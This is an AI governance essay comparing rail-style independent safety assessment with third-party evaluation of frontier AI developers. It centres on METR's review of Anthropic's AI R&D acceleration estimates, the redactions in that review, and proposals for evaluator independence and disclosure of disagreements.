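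In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty was large, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

The figure matters because, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's policy has a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI had "not yet" reached a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible.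 METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The same week, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress, and Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed that threshold.

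METR's review shows why an assessor is useful. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate. But it sounded more certain than the private evidence allowed, and only somebody who had seen both versions could have pointed this out. Under the rail accuracy condition, an estimate this close to a limit would hardly be enough to show that the company was below it.

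### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about acceleration. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would have helped readers judge whether the acceleration was likely to continue.

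Rail law requires the proposer to show the evidence to its assessor, not to the public, so redaction alone doesn't make METR's work less rigorous than a rail assessment. Anthropic's right to decline requests is a larger departure from rail practice, because a rail assessor must have access to everything needed for the assessment.

Still, secrecy does more damage in frontier AI than in rail. A passenger who can't see the evidence for a new signalling system can at least rely on a public body having checked the assessor's competence. Readers of METR's assessment have no such assurance, and METR thought they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that publishing evidence lets outside scientists judge the evaluators and makes it harder for companies to choose friendly ones. This would mean closer scrutiny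 of METR, where Cotra works.

### Which of a rail assessor's tasks nobody performs

| Task of a rail assessor | Nearest equivalent for frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Judge how the proposer assessed the risk | METR did this for selected parts of Anthropic's risk reports |
| Judge the results | METR did this for the same parts, and external evaluators test models for particular risks |
| Check that the whole assessment is consistent | No independent evaluator has this task for each new model |
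| Report before the proposer accepts the risk | External evaluators often do, but METR's reviews of the August report came afterwards |
| See all the necessary evidence | No private evaluator has a legal right to this |
| Show a public body that it is competent and independent | The EU AI Code doesn't require accreditation |

METR published its view of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. The delay could matter a great deal, because Anthropic's staff may have been using the models all that time. A railway, by contrast, needs the assessor's report before it can sign its declaration.

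Developers have begun to fill some of the gaps voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that METR would get access similar to an employee's, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. Anthropic said evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they evaluate. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. These are improvements, but the developer still chooses its evaluators and decides whether they are independent enough. A railway also chooses its assessor, but normally from those that a public authority or accreditation body has approved.

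The European Commission could take on more of this work. The AI Act allows it to request the information it needs to assess a developer's compliance and to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Unlike a rail authority, it doesn't have to demonstrate a substantial risk before asking for more. METR already provides technical assistance to the Commission's AI Office. If METR also became an official assessor, that role would have to stay separate from the work it does at companies' invitation. Rail law requires a similar separation when a safety authority acts as an assessor.

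### Whether rail is really any stricter

A developer could reply that railways also take responsibility for their own safety decisions. The proposer usually chooses the assessor, which may belong to the same organisation. The proposer can reject the assessor's conclusions and signs the final declaration itself. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment, so in that respect it was more independent than many rail assessors, which sell their services to the companies they assess.

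Rail assessors don't have a veto, so this is a fair reply to anyone who wants outside evaluators to have one. It also makes sense to leave the decision with the company, because it knows the system best and might take less care if someone else were responsible for the result.

In rail, the proposer decides within limits that others set. An assessor must examine every significant change, and the criteria for accepting estimated risks must be based on EU law or national rules. A frontier AI developer has much more freedom to choose which risks outsiders review and how much risk to accept. Its claims may also be too vague to check. For example, a signed declaration that the risk of losing control of a model is "low" would commit the developer to very little. Cotra argues that AI companies' statements about this risk are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and that the first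 priority should be to produce better evidence.

The rail rule on disagreements would be easier to copy, because it doesn't require a new institution or an agreed way to measure risk. The EU AI Code already requires a developer to report whether and how external evaluators influenced its decision to release a model. Under the rail rule, the developer would also have to answer the objections it rejected. For example, METR thought Anthropic's July models might have crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic would have had to accept that view or explain in writing why it disagreed.
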